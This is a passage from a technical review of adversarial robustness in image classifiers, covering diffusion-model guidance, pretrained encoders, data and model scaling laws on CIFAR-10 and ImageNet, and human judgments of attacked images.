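| WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Guidance improved both kinds of accuracy in every row. It raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points without generated images but only 0.7 to 1.2 points with them, so the images and the representations probably supply much of the same information. The transformer's clean accuracy of 95.13% is about what a WideResNet reaches with standard training. But a transformer given standard training on the same 50 million images might score higher, so it is uncertain how much clean accuracy this network lost by being trained for robustness.

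Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy images would guide training as well as the diffusion model does. They trained the diffusion model's encoder as an ordinary classifier of noisy images and used its representations instead. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% reached without guidance. Learning to generate images seems to produce features that a classifier of noisy images doesn't learn.

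They also counted how many principal directions of its representation the classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it needed 14. Adding guidance raised this to 42, adding generated images lowered it to 11, and adding both gave 15. Apparently, guidance leads the network to spread its evidence over more features, while generated images lead it to rely on fewer. The two methods can therefore help in different ways, even though their gains overlap.

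### Starting from a pretrained encoder

On ImageNet, researchers can start adversarial training from an encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs. Huang and colleagues did this with a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) from DINOv3, a family of encoders trained without labels. They used a radius of 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack.

| Adversarial fine-tuning | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
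|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With generated images and guidance | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Even the first row compares well with the average robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey, which has 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy. Every network in the table started from DINOv3, so the table shows the effect of adding generated images and guidance to pretraining, but not the effect of pretraining itself.

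Pretraining on a large dataset may also help without adversarial training, at least against changes other than l_p-bounded perturbations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks had no limit on perturbation size and included geometric patterns laid over the picture, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions.

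On average, the attacks' success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images, or about 13 points lower over the whole range of dataset sizes. Larger datasets tend to be used with larger models, so the data doesn't account for all of this difference. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on a carefully selected dataset. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

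Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures with geometric patterns. These networks were robust to new pattern shapes but not to new colours, so their robustness again extended only to perturbations similar to those used in training. None of these tests measures robustness in an l_p ball, so they are not evidence that a larger collection would reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

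### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further larger networks and more generated images could take CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven sets of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, which combines clean and perturbed images as TRADES does:

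loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + L_0

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. L_0 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. B and L_0 depend on the quality of the generated images, so a better generator makes each extra image more useful and lowers L_0.

The fitted curves show how best to divide computation between a larger network and more images. With good images and ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large, because additional poor images add little.

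Earlier record-holding models did not use this balance. Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous best robustness with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for inference. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, two percentage points above Huang and colleagues' later transformer.

According to the formula, robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The best network needed a little over 10^21, about a billionth as many. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and it assumes that architectures and training methods stay the same. Still, it gives strong reason to think that scale alone will not close the gap.

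### Images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and people often disagreed with the original labels too. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. The researchers estimated from this that about 10% of the attacked test images no longer fit their labels, so a network that always agreed with people would score about 90%. By that standard, 74% is about four fifths of the achievable score.

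The human estimate is very close to the predicted plateau, but this may be partly a coincidence. The human study was small, and the plateau comes from a curve fitted to much weaker networks. The 90% figure is also not a worst case for people, because the attack searched for images that fool a network. An attack aimed at people might find more images that they misread.

Tramèr and colleagues had shown that perturbations can change an image's correct label on MNIST at much larger radii, and this result shows the same at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The perturbations probably change what people see more often when the attacked network is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite ImageNet experiments in which images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily than images made to fool standard networks.

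Wrong labels inside the ball also limit how much extra data can improve clean accuracy, because adding images doesn't remove them. Bartoldson and colleagues propose attacks that produce only images consistent with their labels. A smaller radius would also avoid many of the mislabelled images, and attacks at small radii already reduce accuracy only slightly. At 2/255, Huang and colleagues' transformer classifies 91.74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, 3.4 points below its clean accuracy.
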